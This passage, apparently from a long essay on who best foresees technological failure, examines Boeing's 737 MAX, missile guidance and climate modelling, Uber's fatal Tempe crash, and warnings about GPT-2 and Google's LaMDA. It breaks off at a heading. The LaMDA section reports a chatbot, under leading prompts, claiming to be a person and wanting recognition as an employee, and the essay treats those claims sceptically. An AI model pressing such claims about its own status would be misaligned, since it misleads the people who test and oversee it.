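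Boeing's leaders could not explain the messages even after both crashes. In a Senate exchange published by the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell (2019), Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said the company had been unable to talk to Forkner because he had left. Cantwell replied that Boeing therefore could not know what he or others had failed to disclose.

### Two warnings of other kinds

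Ed Pierson's warning was much more forceful than the engineers' questions, but it was about factory conditions, not MCAS. He was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the MAX. On 9 June 2018 he wrote to the head of the 737 programme that workers were exhausted and were bypassing established procedures under pressure to meet the schedule. He recommended pausing the production line and wrote that he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane". Boeing kept raising production, and Pierson retired in August. *The Seattle Times* reported that the factory was about 31,000 jobs behind schedule by early September, so he was right that it was in trouble.

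Both aircraft that crashed came off the production line soon after his email. But Pierson had no part in the design and did not know about its flaws, and the committee found no evidence that the production problems he identified had contributed to either crash. The faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was a refurbished part that a mechanic had fitted the day before the crash. For the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft, Ethiopian investigators later blamed electrical defects from production, while the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that something, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor. Even if the Ethiopian investigators are right, the design of MCAS allowed one bad sensor to endanger the aircraft.

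Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer, filed an internal complaint in 2019, after the crashes. He alleged that managers had rejected safety features for the MAX because of their cost and the risk that pilots would need more training. One was synthetic airspeed, already used on Boeing's 787, which estimates an aircraft's speed from other data, including satellite positioning and the angle of attack. It gives pilots a substitute if the normal airspeed readings fail, and it can help expose a faulty angle-of-attack sensor.

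Boeing's files support part of Ewbank's account. In 2013 a technical pilot objected that making synthetic airspeed standard on the MAX would probably jeopardise the plan to avoid simulator training, but an internal document from March 2014 still recommended the feature for the 737. The committee thought the feature might have given the Lion Air pilots another clue that a sensor had failed. Ewbank's complaint therefore has some bearing on the crashes, although synthetic airspeed would not necessarily have stopped MCAS. He complained too late to prevent either crash, but the feature had been proposed before both.

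### Whether the builders knew

At a hearing in October 2019 the committee showed Muilenburg the 2015 email about the single sensor. He answered that if Boeing "knew everything we know now", it would have made different decisions, Aerospace America reported. Boeing's employees had already known or recorded most of what it needed, but not in one place:

| Fact about the MAX | Who knew it | Who did not |
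|---|---|---|
| One faulty sensor could trigger MCAS | Staff at the June 2016 meeting | Teal |
| MCAS could activate repeatedly | The test pilot who met the problem in June 2016 | Teal |
| MCAS now worked at low speeds | Leverkuhn and Teal | Forkner until November 2016, judging by his messages |
| A test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond | Authors of the internal design document | Leverkuhn and Teal |
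| Boeing was asking to remove MCAS from the manual | Forkner | Leverkuhn |

Teal was responsible for the aircraft's design, testing and certification, so it was formally his job to see how these facts fitted together. But no engineers reported to him directly, and he told the committee that he had approved MCAS without knowing three of these facts. A panel advising the US Department of Transportation found that the certification process had not required anyone to assess the risk of the whole system in operation.

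By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, and information about MCAS reached separate groups within the agency. Boeing says it repeatedly told regulators about MCAS's wider operating range and that FAA staff saw the new version in flight tests. But the FAA group that set pilot training requirements did not learn of the change until after the Lion Air crash.

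Boeing's files, taken together, therefore support the claim that "the builders knew", but almost no single builder knew all the relevant facts. The most likely exceptions are the people who worked on the internal design document. Its March 2016 version contained both the new 2.5-degree limit and the ten-second result, and at least four authorised representatives prepared, reviewed, approved or received copies of the six versions. Anyone among them who also knew about the single sensor knew nearly all the relevant facts.

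Hindsight makes the danger look more obvious than it was. The committee chose a handful of emails from a huge archive after two crashes, when its staff knew what to look for, so the selection doesn't show how many similar questions turned out to be harmless. Still, these questions were easy to check. An outsider with access to the design could have confirmed that MCAS used one sensor, and Boeing could have repeated the simulator test with more pilots and all the alarms sounding. Neither check required the kind of expert judgment that the Challenger managers needed from Boisjoly to interpret the soot.

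### What airline pilots could have added

Most airline pilots had never heard of MCAS. Southwest had received a description of it in 2014, before Boeing made it stronger, but its pilots had not. Airline pilots did know from experience how crews behave when several alarms go off at once, which the designers had assumed rather than tested. Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who had landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that Boeing had wrongly treated pilots as the ultimate safeguard against an MCAS failure. He said pilots should face such emergencies in a simulator before facing them in flight. He testified after the crashes, but the regulators' panel found that past accidents had shown pilots taking much longer to react than the guidance suggested.

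The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault on a flight from Denpasar to Jakarta. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised the problem and told the crew to use the cutout switches, and they landed safely. This supports Boeing's view that the standard procedure could work, but most flights have no spare pilot free to diagnose a fault while the other two struggle to control the aircraft. The captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know how the fault had been handled. Outsiders, too, had failed to pass useful knowledge to the people who needed it.

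Boeing told airlines about MCAS on 10 November 2018, less than two weeks after the Lion Air crash. Four months later the Ethiopian pilots used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the stabiliser back by hand. They restored power to the stabiliser motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

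## Missile guidance and climate models: two studies of who sees the uncertainty

The investigators of the Challenger and 737 MAX disasters knew the outcomes, so they could pick out the doubts that had mattered. Two researchers have studied technologies without starting from a disaster, and compared the builders' confidence with other people's. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that the engineers behind American missile guidance were less sure of its accuracy than the officials who relied on it. In *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen found that people who build climate models were sometimes worse at seeing the models' faults than some of the scientists who used them.

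### The accuracy of a missile nobody has fired in war

Cold War intercontinental missiles steered themselves without outside signals. Accelerometers measured acceleration, gyroscopes tracked orientation, and a computer added up the readings to work out the missile's speed and position. The engines burned for only the first few minutes, and the warhead then coasted for most of half an hour. A speed error of a tenth of a metre per second when the engines stopped could put it hundreds of metres off target.

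That mattered because the targets included enemy missiles in concrete silos. Planners rated a warhead's power against such targets with a formula:

*K* = *Y*^(2/3) / *CEP*²

Here *Y* is the explosive yield and *CEP*, the circular error probable, is the radius of the circle within which half the warheads should land. Halving the *CEP* quadruples *K*, which is as much as multiplying the yield by eight would. The argument over whether either superpower could destroy the other's missiles in a first strike therefore depended heavily on accuracy.

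Nobody could measure that accuracy directly. The US Air Force fired its test missiles from California to Kwajalein, an atoll in the Pacific. In a war, the missiles would have flown north over the Arctic, where the Earth's gravity varies differently, and come down through the weather over the Soviet Union. Critics argued that an error common to all the wartime flights could shift every warhead off target in the same direction. The tests at Kwajalein could show how tightly the warheads clustered, but not whether the cluster would shift on another route. In 1974 Congress refused to fund test flights from working silos in Montana, which would have crossed several states.

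Engineers had to infer the wartime figure. They tested accelerometers on centrifuges and guidance units on rocket sleds, then combined the results with data from the Pacific flights in a mathematical model of the errors. They used this model to predict a flight that no missile had made. MacKenzie was interested in the judgement this required, since at each step people had to agree that a test was enough like the real thing to count. His book won a prize from the Society for Social Studies of Science. *Donald MacKenzie's Inventing Accuracy and the Science Wars* (Chaudhury, 2019) suggests that the book's ideas about testing may also apply to AI.

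### The certainty trough

MacKenzie summed up who believed the accuracy figures with a curve he called the certainty trough, which plots people's uncertainty against their distance from the place where the knowledge is made. Uncertainty is fairly high among the people who produce the figures. It is lowest among people who are committed to the technology but only use the figures, such as programme managers and military officers, and highest among people who are hostile to the institutions involved or committed to a rival technology.

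Guidance engineers were MacKenzie's main evidence for the left-hand side of the certainty trough, where people close to a technology are aware of its uncertainties. They had tested the instruments and knew how many assumptions were needed to predict a miss distance from a laboratory reading. In interviews, they acknowledged doubts that were missing from the official figures, though this did not mean they expected the missiles to fail. An officer who was given the same result as a single number in a briefing had much less reason to doubt it.

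The doubters on the right-hand side included supporters of the bomber, which competed with the missile for money and prestige. Senator Barry Goldwater, a general in the Air Force Reserve, said in 1964 that America's long-range missiles were not dependable. Some opponents of the nuclear build-up also doubted the accuracy figures, because without great accuracy a first strike would not work and the case for new missiles looked weaker.

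MacKenzie (1998) returned to the idea in *The Certainty Trough*. He called it an oversimplification to expect, as many do, that those who know a technology best trust it most and the ignorant fear it. The gap between engineers' and managers' estimates at NASA fits his curve well.

The curve is only a sketch, and some people don't fit it. It would place James Schlesinger, the US defence secretary, near the bottom of the trough, but in 1974 he told senators that flights from California were little help in working out missiles' accuracy against the Soviet Union. The right-hand side is also true almost by definition, because people grouped together for their hostility to a technology can be expected to doubt it.

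MacKenzie could show that the engineers were less certain than the managers, but not how much doubt was justified, because nobody has fired these missiles in a war. Still, the engineers' doubt is hard to explain by self-interest. They had little to gain from admitting the limits of their own figures, unlike a bomber supporter who criticized the missile.

### Why a model's builders may miss its faults

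A general circulation model, the kind of climate model that Lahsen studied, divides the atmosphere and oceans into a grid and uses the laws of physics to calculate how air, water and heat move between the cells. Many clouds are smaller than a cell, so modellers represent their effects with approximate formulas. They can then double the carbon dioxide in the model and see how the simulated climate changes.

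Lahsen interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists who dealt with them, and spent long periods observing them. The National Science Foundation funded her doctoral project at Rice University from 1995 to 1998. She claimed that modellers sometimes lost their critical distance, and that some people close to the models but less invested in them could then see the shortcomings better. She did not find that modellers were generally unaware of uncertainty.

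One cause was modellers' attachment to their own simulations. A modeller may spend years getting a simulation to behave, and then find it hard to look at the result as a stranger would. The modeller's publications, grants and standing in the field also depend on other people finding the model credible. An atmospheric scientist who mostly works with measurements loses much less when a model turns out to handle clouds badly.

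Everyday speech made the problem worse. Modellers would talk about "the ocean" warming when they meant the ocean in their simulation, and one told Lahsen that it was easy to forget the difference after working with the model for most of the day. In *Escape from model-land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) later called this state of mind "model-land", in which researchers judge simulations against other simulations and treat the imperfections as fully known. Thompson and Smith warn that the best answer available there can still be a poor guide to a decision in the real world.

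The code had also grown too large for one person to know. Brenna, who runs climate models but did not build them, writes in *Cultures of simulations vs. cultures of calculations revisited* that even the developers of major parts generally have limited knowledge of the other parts. But he adds that users like him know less than the developers about how the code works in detail, so the code's size alone cannot give users an advantage. The users who do better must know something else, usually about the real atmosphere.

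### When the model and the measurements disagree

A study from Sweden shows how researchers can keep using a model that matches the evidence poorly. For *Credulous Modellers and Suspicious Experimentalists*, Sundberg (2006) observed and interviewed meteorologists at Stockholm University in 2003. Some built simulations and others measured the atmosphere in the field. Very few did both, because each skill took a long time to learn. Most of the simulations covered a limited area rather than the globe, but they used much of the same physics as climate models.

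The modellers held strict views about evidence in principle. One said that a single dataset a model could not deal with was enough to rule it out. In practice, Sundberg found, they did not reject models for this. They often blamed a mismatch on the measurements, which might cover the wrong variables or record details far smaller than a grid cell. One said that rebuilding a model to make better use of the available data would take too long, and that changing one part could upset the rest.

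The field researchers thought the modellers should have considered earlier what it was possible to measure. One field researcher complained that checking a particular aspect of a simulation would take "a million airplanes at the same time in the air".

Modellers are sometimes right to blame the data. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2013) points out in *On mismatches between models and observations* that measurements, like models, reflect the world only partially. A mismatch can come from a fault in the model, a fault in the data or an unfair comparison between them. The modeller may be best able to tell which it is, but also has the most to lose if the model is at fault. The Stockholm interviews can't show how often the modellers were right to blame the data, because Sundberg studied how the two groups argued rather than which group was correct.

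### How far the two studies conflict

MacKenzie's curve depends on distinguishing people who make knowledge from people who use it, but Lahsen argues that climate modelling has no clear line between them. A modeller might write the ocean code and take the cloud code from colleagues, which makes her a maker of one and a user of the other. If she trusts the cloud code too much, she is doing what MacKenzie would expect of a committed user.

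The conflict is real only if she also trusts her own ocean code too much. She might, because she wrote it and is therefore more attached to it than anyone else. The size of the model explains only why she misses faults in other people's work. Lahsen's evidence therefore challenges the idea of a single group called "the makers" more than the idea that people know the weaknesses of the part they made.

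The studies also measure different things. MacKenzie's curve describes how confident people feel about a technology, whereas Lahsen examines who can find its faults. She takes the curve to imply that producers are the best judges of their technology's accuracy, and she disputes this. A guidance engineer could have had general doubts about a missile without knowing which part would fail. A modeller may likewise agree that all models are imperfect but overlook a specific fault in the one she is working on. The Society for Cultural Anthropology's *A Journey into Model Land* reports that even people who work closely with climate models recognise that the models are likely to be wrong. This supports MacKenzie on confidence but does not affect Lahsen's point about specific faults.

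Neither study suggests that hostile outsiders know best. The critics whom Lahsen took most seriously were atmospheric scientists who knew both the models and the weather. Her *Technocracy, Democracy, and U.S. Climate Politics* (2005) describes how political interests had backed media campaigns since the early 1990s to shape what Americans believed about climate change. Someone persuaded by such a campaign could be very uncertain about climate models without having learned anything about them.

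Sometimes an informed newcomer can see the uncertainty without inside access. Erica Thompson, who described model-land with a co-author, began a doctorate by reading the published research on how climate change would affect North Atlantic storms. In an interview on Play Podcasts, she recalled finding that models disagreed on whether the storms would move north or south and grow stronger or weaker. The researchers' error ranges often did not overlap, so at least some of them had to be too narrow. A team working on one model could miss this, but anyone who compared the papers could see it and show it to others. The comparison could not show which model was wrong, or why.

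### What interviews can and cannot reveal

People may also see a fault and discuss it frankly with colleagues while sounding certain in public. Early models that joined an ocean to an atmosphere tended to drift towards an unrealistic climate, so some modellers corrected the flows of heat and water between the two by hand, a practice known as flux adjustment. For *Adjusting to Policy Expectations in Climate Change Modeling*, Shackley, Risbey and colleagues asked 19 modellers about this practice in the 1990s. Many preferred to keep the discussion among themselves, apparently because they feared that opponents of climate science would exploit it.

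Lahsen's method suited this difficulty, because an observer who stays for months hears what people say when they are not addressing the public. But she had no count of the faults that builders and users found or missed, so "sometimes less able" cannot be turned into a rate. The models' critics in her study were also not neutral, since scientists who work with measurements compete with modellers for money and influence, and may exaggerate their rivals' credulity. MacKenzie relied on interviews and documents, but secrecy hid much of the data, and some of the engineers he interviewed were recalling work from decades before. Both studied one field closely, which helps explain how confidence arises but reveals little about how common the pattern is.

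### How often the world answers back

The two fields differ in how easily builders can check their work, which may explain part of the disagreement. Repeated tests on a stand could reveal a gyroscope's faults regardless of what its designer thought of it, but guidance engineers could not fly a missile over the Arctic to a Soviet silo. Climate modellers can compare a simulation with past weather, but Petersen (2008) notes in *The practice of climate simulation and its social and political context* that nobody can run a controlled experiment on the whole climate. Modellers have had to wait decades to check their projections.

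Some of that wait is now over. The climate scientist Tiffany Shaw told Quanta Magazine, for *A 3D Model of Earth* (2025), that her field had been "predicting worlds we couldn't see for a very long time". The warming that followed has matched the models' main predictions, but it has also exposed shortcomings that modellers are using to improve the models. So the builders were right to trust the broad result, even if Lahsen was right that they could miss faults in the detail.

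This suggests a testable prediction. Makers should be the best judges of a system's faults when they can check it against the real world often and cheaply, because frequent failures correct the bias that comes from their attachment to it. When such checks are rare or expensive, makers should lose some of that advantage to close users who know from other work how the real world behaves. Makers also have to carry out the checks available to them. Boeing could have repeated its simulator test with more pilots at little cost, but did not.

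Weather and climate models would be a good way to test this prediction. The UK's Met Office uses versions of the same model for both, but only the weather forecasts can be checked within days. Researchers could ask the builders and close users of each version to list the faults they expect, then score the lists against new observations. If the prediction is correct, the builders should outscore the users by more on the weather version. If the builders do equally well on both versions, attachment matters less than Lahsen thought.

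## Uber's self-driving car in Tempe, 2018

Unlike the missile engineers and climate modellers, Uber could watch its self-driving cars fail every day. By late 2017 the test fleet was covering about 10,000 miles a day. On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, an operations manager in the self-driving unit, warned executives that the cars were having far too many accidents. Five days later one of the cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

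Miller helped run the tests but did not write the software. He worked on Uber's self-driving trucks and had previously worked on Google's self-driving car project, now Waymo. The journalist Amir Efrati published Miller's email nine months later in The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. Gizmodo reported that fifteen former and five current employees corroborated what Miller had written.

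### What Miller told the executives

Miller sent his 890-word message to Eric Meyhofer, who ran the self-driving unit, and to six other executives and lawyers. "The cars are routinely in accidents resulting in damage," he wrote, and he blamed both the technology and the backup operators behind the wheel. He reported that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February and that the fleet was hitting something every 15,000 miles. He also reported near misses as often as every 100 miles and operators taking control every one to three miles, according to The Verge's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving program just days before fatal collision* (2018).

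The two damage figures roughly agree. A fleet that drives 10,000 miles a day and hits something every 15,000 miles will have a collision every day and a half. Uber had advertised its mileage as a sign of progress, and Miller used it to calculate the accident rate.

His figure for takeovers also fits documents that had leaked a year earlier. In March 2017 operators were taking over about every 0.67 miles on one Arizona route and every 1.3 miles on another, according to BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*. Shortly after the crash, 12 News relayed a *New York Times* report that Uber was struggling to reach 13 miles per takeover in Arizona, while Waymo averaged about 5,600 in California. That comparison is unfair to Uber, because Google's published figures had left out thousands of routine takeovers a year. A takeover can also mean that the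 operator is doing the job well.

Miller wrote that one Uber car had driven along a pavement for several metres, and that managers had "essentially ignored" the incident until he spoke up. At Waymo, he wrote, the same behaviour might have grounded the entire fleet for weeks. When he pressed for an investigation into a near-crash in November 2017, he was told that "incidents like that happen all of the time", according to Packt's *Uber manager warned the leadership team of the inadequacy of safety procedures* (2018). This closely resembles what Vaughan found at NASA, where people had grown used to damaged seals. Miller could compare Uber with Waymo, which may be why he had not grown used to Uber's accidents.

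He asked Uber to put two people in every car again, stop testing after any accident and review every incident immediately. He wanted everyone from developers to operators to be able to ground the fleet, and more staff to have access to the incident database. He also suggested cutting the fleet by up to 85 per cent, which he thought would not slow development because the cars were already collecting more data than Uber needed.

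None of the seven recipients replied, though Miller's own manager told him the team would look into it. He left Uber three days after sending the email, before the crash, according to Computing's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving vehicle programme*.

There are some reasons to be wary of him. The BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident* noted that by the time the email became public, he was working for a self-driving truck company led by Anthony Levandowski, whom Uber had fired. In the email he also praised the safety procedures of his own truck programme and criticised the car programme by comparison. But he wrote privately to people who could check his numbers.

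### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the agency that also examined the 737 MAX crashes, spent 20 months on the Tempe crash. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's sensors and software, travelling at about 44 mph at night on a lit road. In the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), investigators list what the software made of Herzberg from the moment it detected her, about 350 feet ahead:

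| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
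| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The changing labels were so harmful because the software discarded an object's previous positions and started again whenever its label changed. It normally predicted the object's path from those positions and from a likely goal for that type of object, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Herzberg was walking across the road from the car's left, and the software kept discarding the positions that showed she was moving.

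The software also never assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could still have predicted such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it had kept labelling that person a pedestrian, and it never labelled Herzberg as one.

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for one second. Uber had built in this pause to keep the system's false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. During the pause, the software was supposed to check the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but no alarm told the operator that the pause had begun. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent a crash. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually, even though braking hard would have made the impact less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

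By the time the pause began, the car could not have avoided Herzberg within the braking limits Uber had set, so the pause alone did not cause the crash. The NTSB accepted that a short pause might be reasonable in an experimental system, but objected that Uber had removed so many other safeguards. For example, Uber switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk, assuming perfect sensors. Its emergency braking avoided a collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

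That left the operator to watch the road, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

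### The email against the findings

Miller's request for a second person in each car was the one most relevant to the crash. Uber had used two operators per car until the autumn of 2017, when it gave one operator both jobs so that it could run more cars. The NTSB found that this made the remaining operator's job harder and removed a safeguard. A second operator might have noticed Herzberg, and would probably have noticed that the driver was watching a television show.

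Miller was also right about the organisation. Fortune (2018) reported that he urged the unit to work on "establishing a culture rooted in safety", and the NTSB traced Uber's failings to an "inadequate safety culture". The unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, but had no experience in safety management.

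His complaint that operators lacked proper training fits this crash less well. The operator had completed a three-week course and driven the route 73 times in self-driving mode. She had no reprimands and had won an award for her performance. The NTSB ruled out inexperience as a factor. Supervision had failed. Every car had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules and dismissed nine of them.

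The accident figures are the hardest to reconcile. Uber's records show 37 crashes and other incidents in self-driving mode in the year and a half before Herzberg's death. At Miller's rate for February, the fleet would have reached that number in under three months. And in 33 of the 37, another vehicle had hit the Uber car, usually from behind. The Uber car did the hitting only twice, striking a bent bollard and, after the operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle, a parked car. (Passing pedestrians vandalised the other two.)

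Most of the gap probably comes from what each side counted. The NTSB's figure excludes damage that happened while a person was driving, but Miller was complaining about the operators as well as the software. If so, his damage rate was better evidence of a badly run test programme than of bad software. The software may still have contributed to some of the 33 collisions, because a car that brakes for no reason is likely to be hit from behind, but the count alone cannot show how often that happened.

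Miller knew that the technology was causing accidents, but he did not identify the fault that the investigators found, which was that the software lost track of an object whenever its label changed and made no allowance for people crossing mid-road. He also looks more prophetic than he was because the crash came so soon after his email. A rate of scrapes and near misses can show that a serious accident is likely if nothing changes, but not that it will happen within the week, or how many scrapes to expect for each death.

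### Knowing that a system is dangerous without knowing why

Unlike the Thiokol engineers, who could explain how a cold O-ring would let gas through, Miller had no mechanism to offer. He did not need one, because anyone with the database could count the accidents. That made his warning easier to check than Boisjoly's reading of the soot, or than the impression some OpenAI testers had in April 2025 that something felt wrong with a new version of ChatGPT.

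Warnings of this kind suit systems with learned parts. The NTSB noted that self-driving systems rely on machine learning, which makes them partly opaque, as language models are. No engineer could have looked up how the car would label a woman walking beside a bicycle. But people can record how often the cars go wrong, and those records reflect even faults that nobody has diagnosed. Miller's remedies of driving fewer miles, adding a second person to watch and letting more people stop the tests would each reduce the danger from a fault, even if nobody knew what it was.

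Working in the cars every day would not have revealed the pattern of collisions. The operator's 73 trips around an 11-mile loop add up to about 820 miles. At one collision every 15,000 miles, she had roughly a one in 18 chance of being in one. The car may have seemed reliable to her, and research the NTSB cites shows that the less often a machine fails, the less carefully people watch it. A manager who saw the whole fleet's records would have counted about 14 damaged cars in February alone.

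Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, which should have mattered to the people designing the software. Uber trained operators for this on a closed course with motorised dummies, and the fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Yet the software discarded an object's history and did not consider that pedestrians mid-road might be crossing. Both were ordinary design decisions rather than learned behaviour, so engineers could have found them by reading the design. Knowledge of the hazard was present in Uber's operator training but missing from its software, much as Boeing's staff had each known a different part of the danger in MCAS.

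Outsiders had some warning too. In 2016 Brian Wiedenmeier of the San Francisco Bicycle Coalition warned Uber's staff that the cars were dangerous to cyclists, and Uber put them on the city's streets two days later, according to Cycling Weekly's *Uber warned of self-driving car dangers days before cyclist's death*. Regulators soon stopped the San Francisco tests after one of the cars ran a red light, but Arizona took no such action, as Fortune (2018) pointed out in the week of the crash. Outsiders could know about single incidents and an occasional leak, but they could not calculate the current accident rate without Uber's records, and Arizona did not even require Uber to apply for permission to test.

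### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all road testing the day after the crash and closed its Arizona operation in May, cutting about 200 jobs, according to Automotive Fleet's *Uber to End Self-Driving Vehicle Testing in Arizona* (2018). When Efrati published the email, Uber gave a general statement about returning to the road safely and said its review after the crash had included Miller's concerns.

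Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had adopted much of what Miller had asked for. Each car carried two people again, and any employee could report a concern and request a halt to testing. A new camera system sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the person driving looked away for several seconds. Uber also set up a separate safety department under an experienced safety manager.

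Other changes fixed faults that Miller had not identified. The software now kept an object's history when its label changed and allowed for people crossing mid-road. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second pause. It said that removing the pause had not led to more false alarms, though the cars were now going much more slowly. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her.

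Miller thought such changes should not be left to companies alone. In 2019 he called for far less testing on public roads and for independent audits of every programme, complaining that "Right now conversation is based on trust" (Streetsblog California, 2019). That November, the NTSB recommended that federal regulators require a safety assessment from every developer and evaluate the submissions. At the time, 62 developers had permits to test in California, but only 16 had submitted a voluntary assessment.

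## Warnings that did not hold up: GPT-2 and LaMDA

Two warnings about AI became famous without any disaster, unlike the warnings about Challenger and Uber's cars, which are famous because people died. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, and withheld the full version for fear of misuse. By November it had released the full version and reported no strong evidence of misuse. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said publicly that he believed LaMDA, a chatbot he had been testing, was sentient. Very few researchers agreed with him.

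### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. The model could continue an opening for a page or more. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it wrote something reasonable about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, though it sometimes described fires burning under water. The company feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abuse and automate spam. OpenAI released a version about a twelfth of the size and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

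OpenAI's staff had used a version of GPT-2 that nobody outside the company had seen. But the harm it might do depended mostly on what spammers and propagandists wanted to do and were able to do, and people do not learn that by training language models. When the staff announced that they were withholding it, they admitted they were "not sure that it is the right decision today".

Many outsiders thought OpenAI was wrong to withhold the full GPT-2 model. Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, the day after the announcement, that academics who worked on language had reacted mostly negatively. Some said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract media attention. The digital-rights group EFF objected to "hinting about dangers without backing them up", but did not say whether OpenAI should have released the model.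 The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. It used the nine months to look for evidence. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The May version scored 6.07, the August version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*. The full model, which had worried OpenAI most, was rated barely more credible than the August version, which was already public. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, from white supremacy to anarchism, showing that extremists could do the same.

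OpenAI's staff also watched online forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but nobody writing the code to do it, and the people talking seemed to know little about machine learning. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) attributed the talk to the media attention that followed the announcement, so the warning may have created some of the interest in misuse that it was meant to guard against. They concluded that the threat from less skilled users was "not as immediate as we previously thought".

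Evidence from forums reveals little about governments or serious criminals, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged. Also, few people outside OpenAI had the full model for most of the nine months, so the lack of misuse could not show that releasing it would have been safe. A better test began in November, when anyone could download it, and no large disinformation campaign using GPT-2 has come to light since.

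The warning can be read as a false alarm, in which case the sceptics who had seen only a small version of the model and some samples judged the danger better than its builders. The delay can also be read as a sensible rehearsal, because OpenAI wanted to practise careful release before a mistake could do serious harm. Its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* predicted that the problems of large models would "grow, rather than diminish". The delay also had some results, including the credibility scores and a detector that caught about 95 per cent of GPT-2's text, though OpenAI considered the detector too unreliable to use alone.

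Both readings are partly right, because the warning covered both GPT-2 and the models that would follow. The fear was exaggerated for GPT-2 itself but better founded for text generators in general. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its much stronger models, though the models did not seem to have helped any of them gain much of an audience.

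The rehearsal defence calls for some caution, since anyone can claim afterwards that a false alarm was a rehearsal. It is more credible here because OpenAI described the decision as an experiment on the first day. But the company never said how likely misuse was, how bad it would be or when to expect it, so there was no prediction to compare with what happened.

### Lemoine's conversations with LaMDA

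LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications, was Google's system for building chatbots. SCIFI.radio reported that Lemoine's job was to find out whether it produced discriminatory language or hate speech. Over about six months of conversations, he came to believe that it was a person. He wrote that it had been "incredibly consistent" about what it wanted, which included having Google acknowledge it as an employee and not as property.

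Lemoine and a collaborator took their case to a Google vice president, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who was not persuaded. Lemoine then published a long interview with LaMDA. Google put him on paid leave for breaching confidentiality and dismissed him the following month. He said he had only shared "a discussion that I had with one of my coworkers", according to Dazed.

His evidence was what LaMDA said when he talked to it. In *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, Lemoine (2022) explains that he and the collaborator combined several chats into one interview and edited some of their own prompts, but never LaMDA's replies. LaMDA first introduced itself as an "automatic language model". Lemoine then told it he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. LaMDA agreed and said it was a person. Later it said it enjoyed spending time with friends and family, though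 it had no family.

Google said that its ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's claims and found much more evidence against them than for them. Most researchers who commented objected that LaMDA had learned from a vast amount of human writing and conversation, in which people constantly describe their feelings. It would therefore produce such descriptions whether or not it felt anything, so they were hardly evidence either way. The writer Janelle Shane illustrated this by interviewing GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, as though it were a squirrel. GPT-3 replied that being a squirrel was very exciting.

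A fairer test would look for behaviour that is much more likely in a sentient system than in a good imitator. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner had suggested one in 2017, which was to keep an AI system from learning what people say about consciousness and see whether it came up with the idea of consciousness by itself. Nobody could run this test on LaMDA, because its training text was full of what people say about it.

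### Why six months of practice did not help

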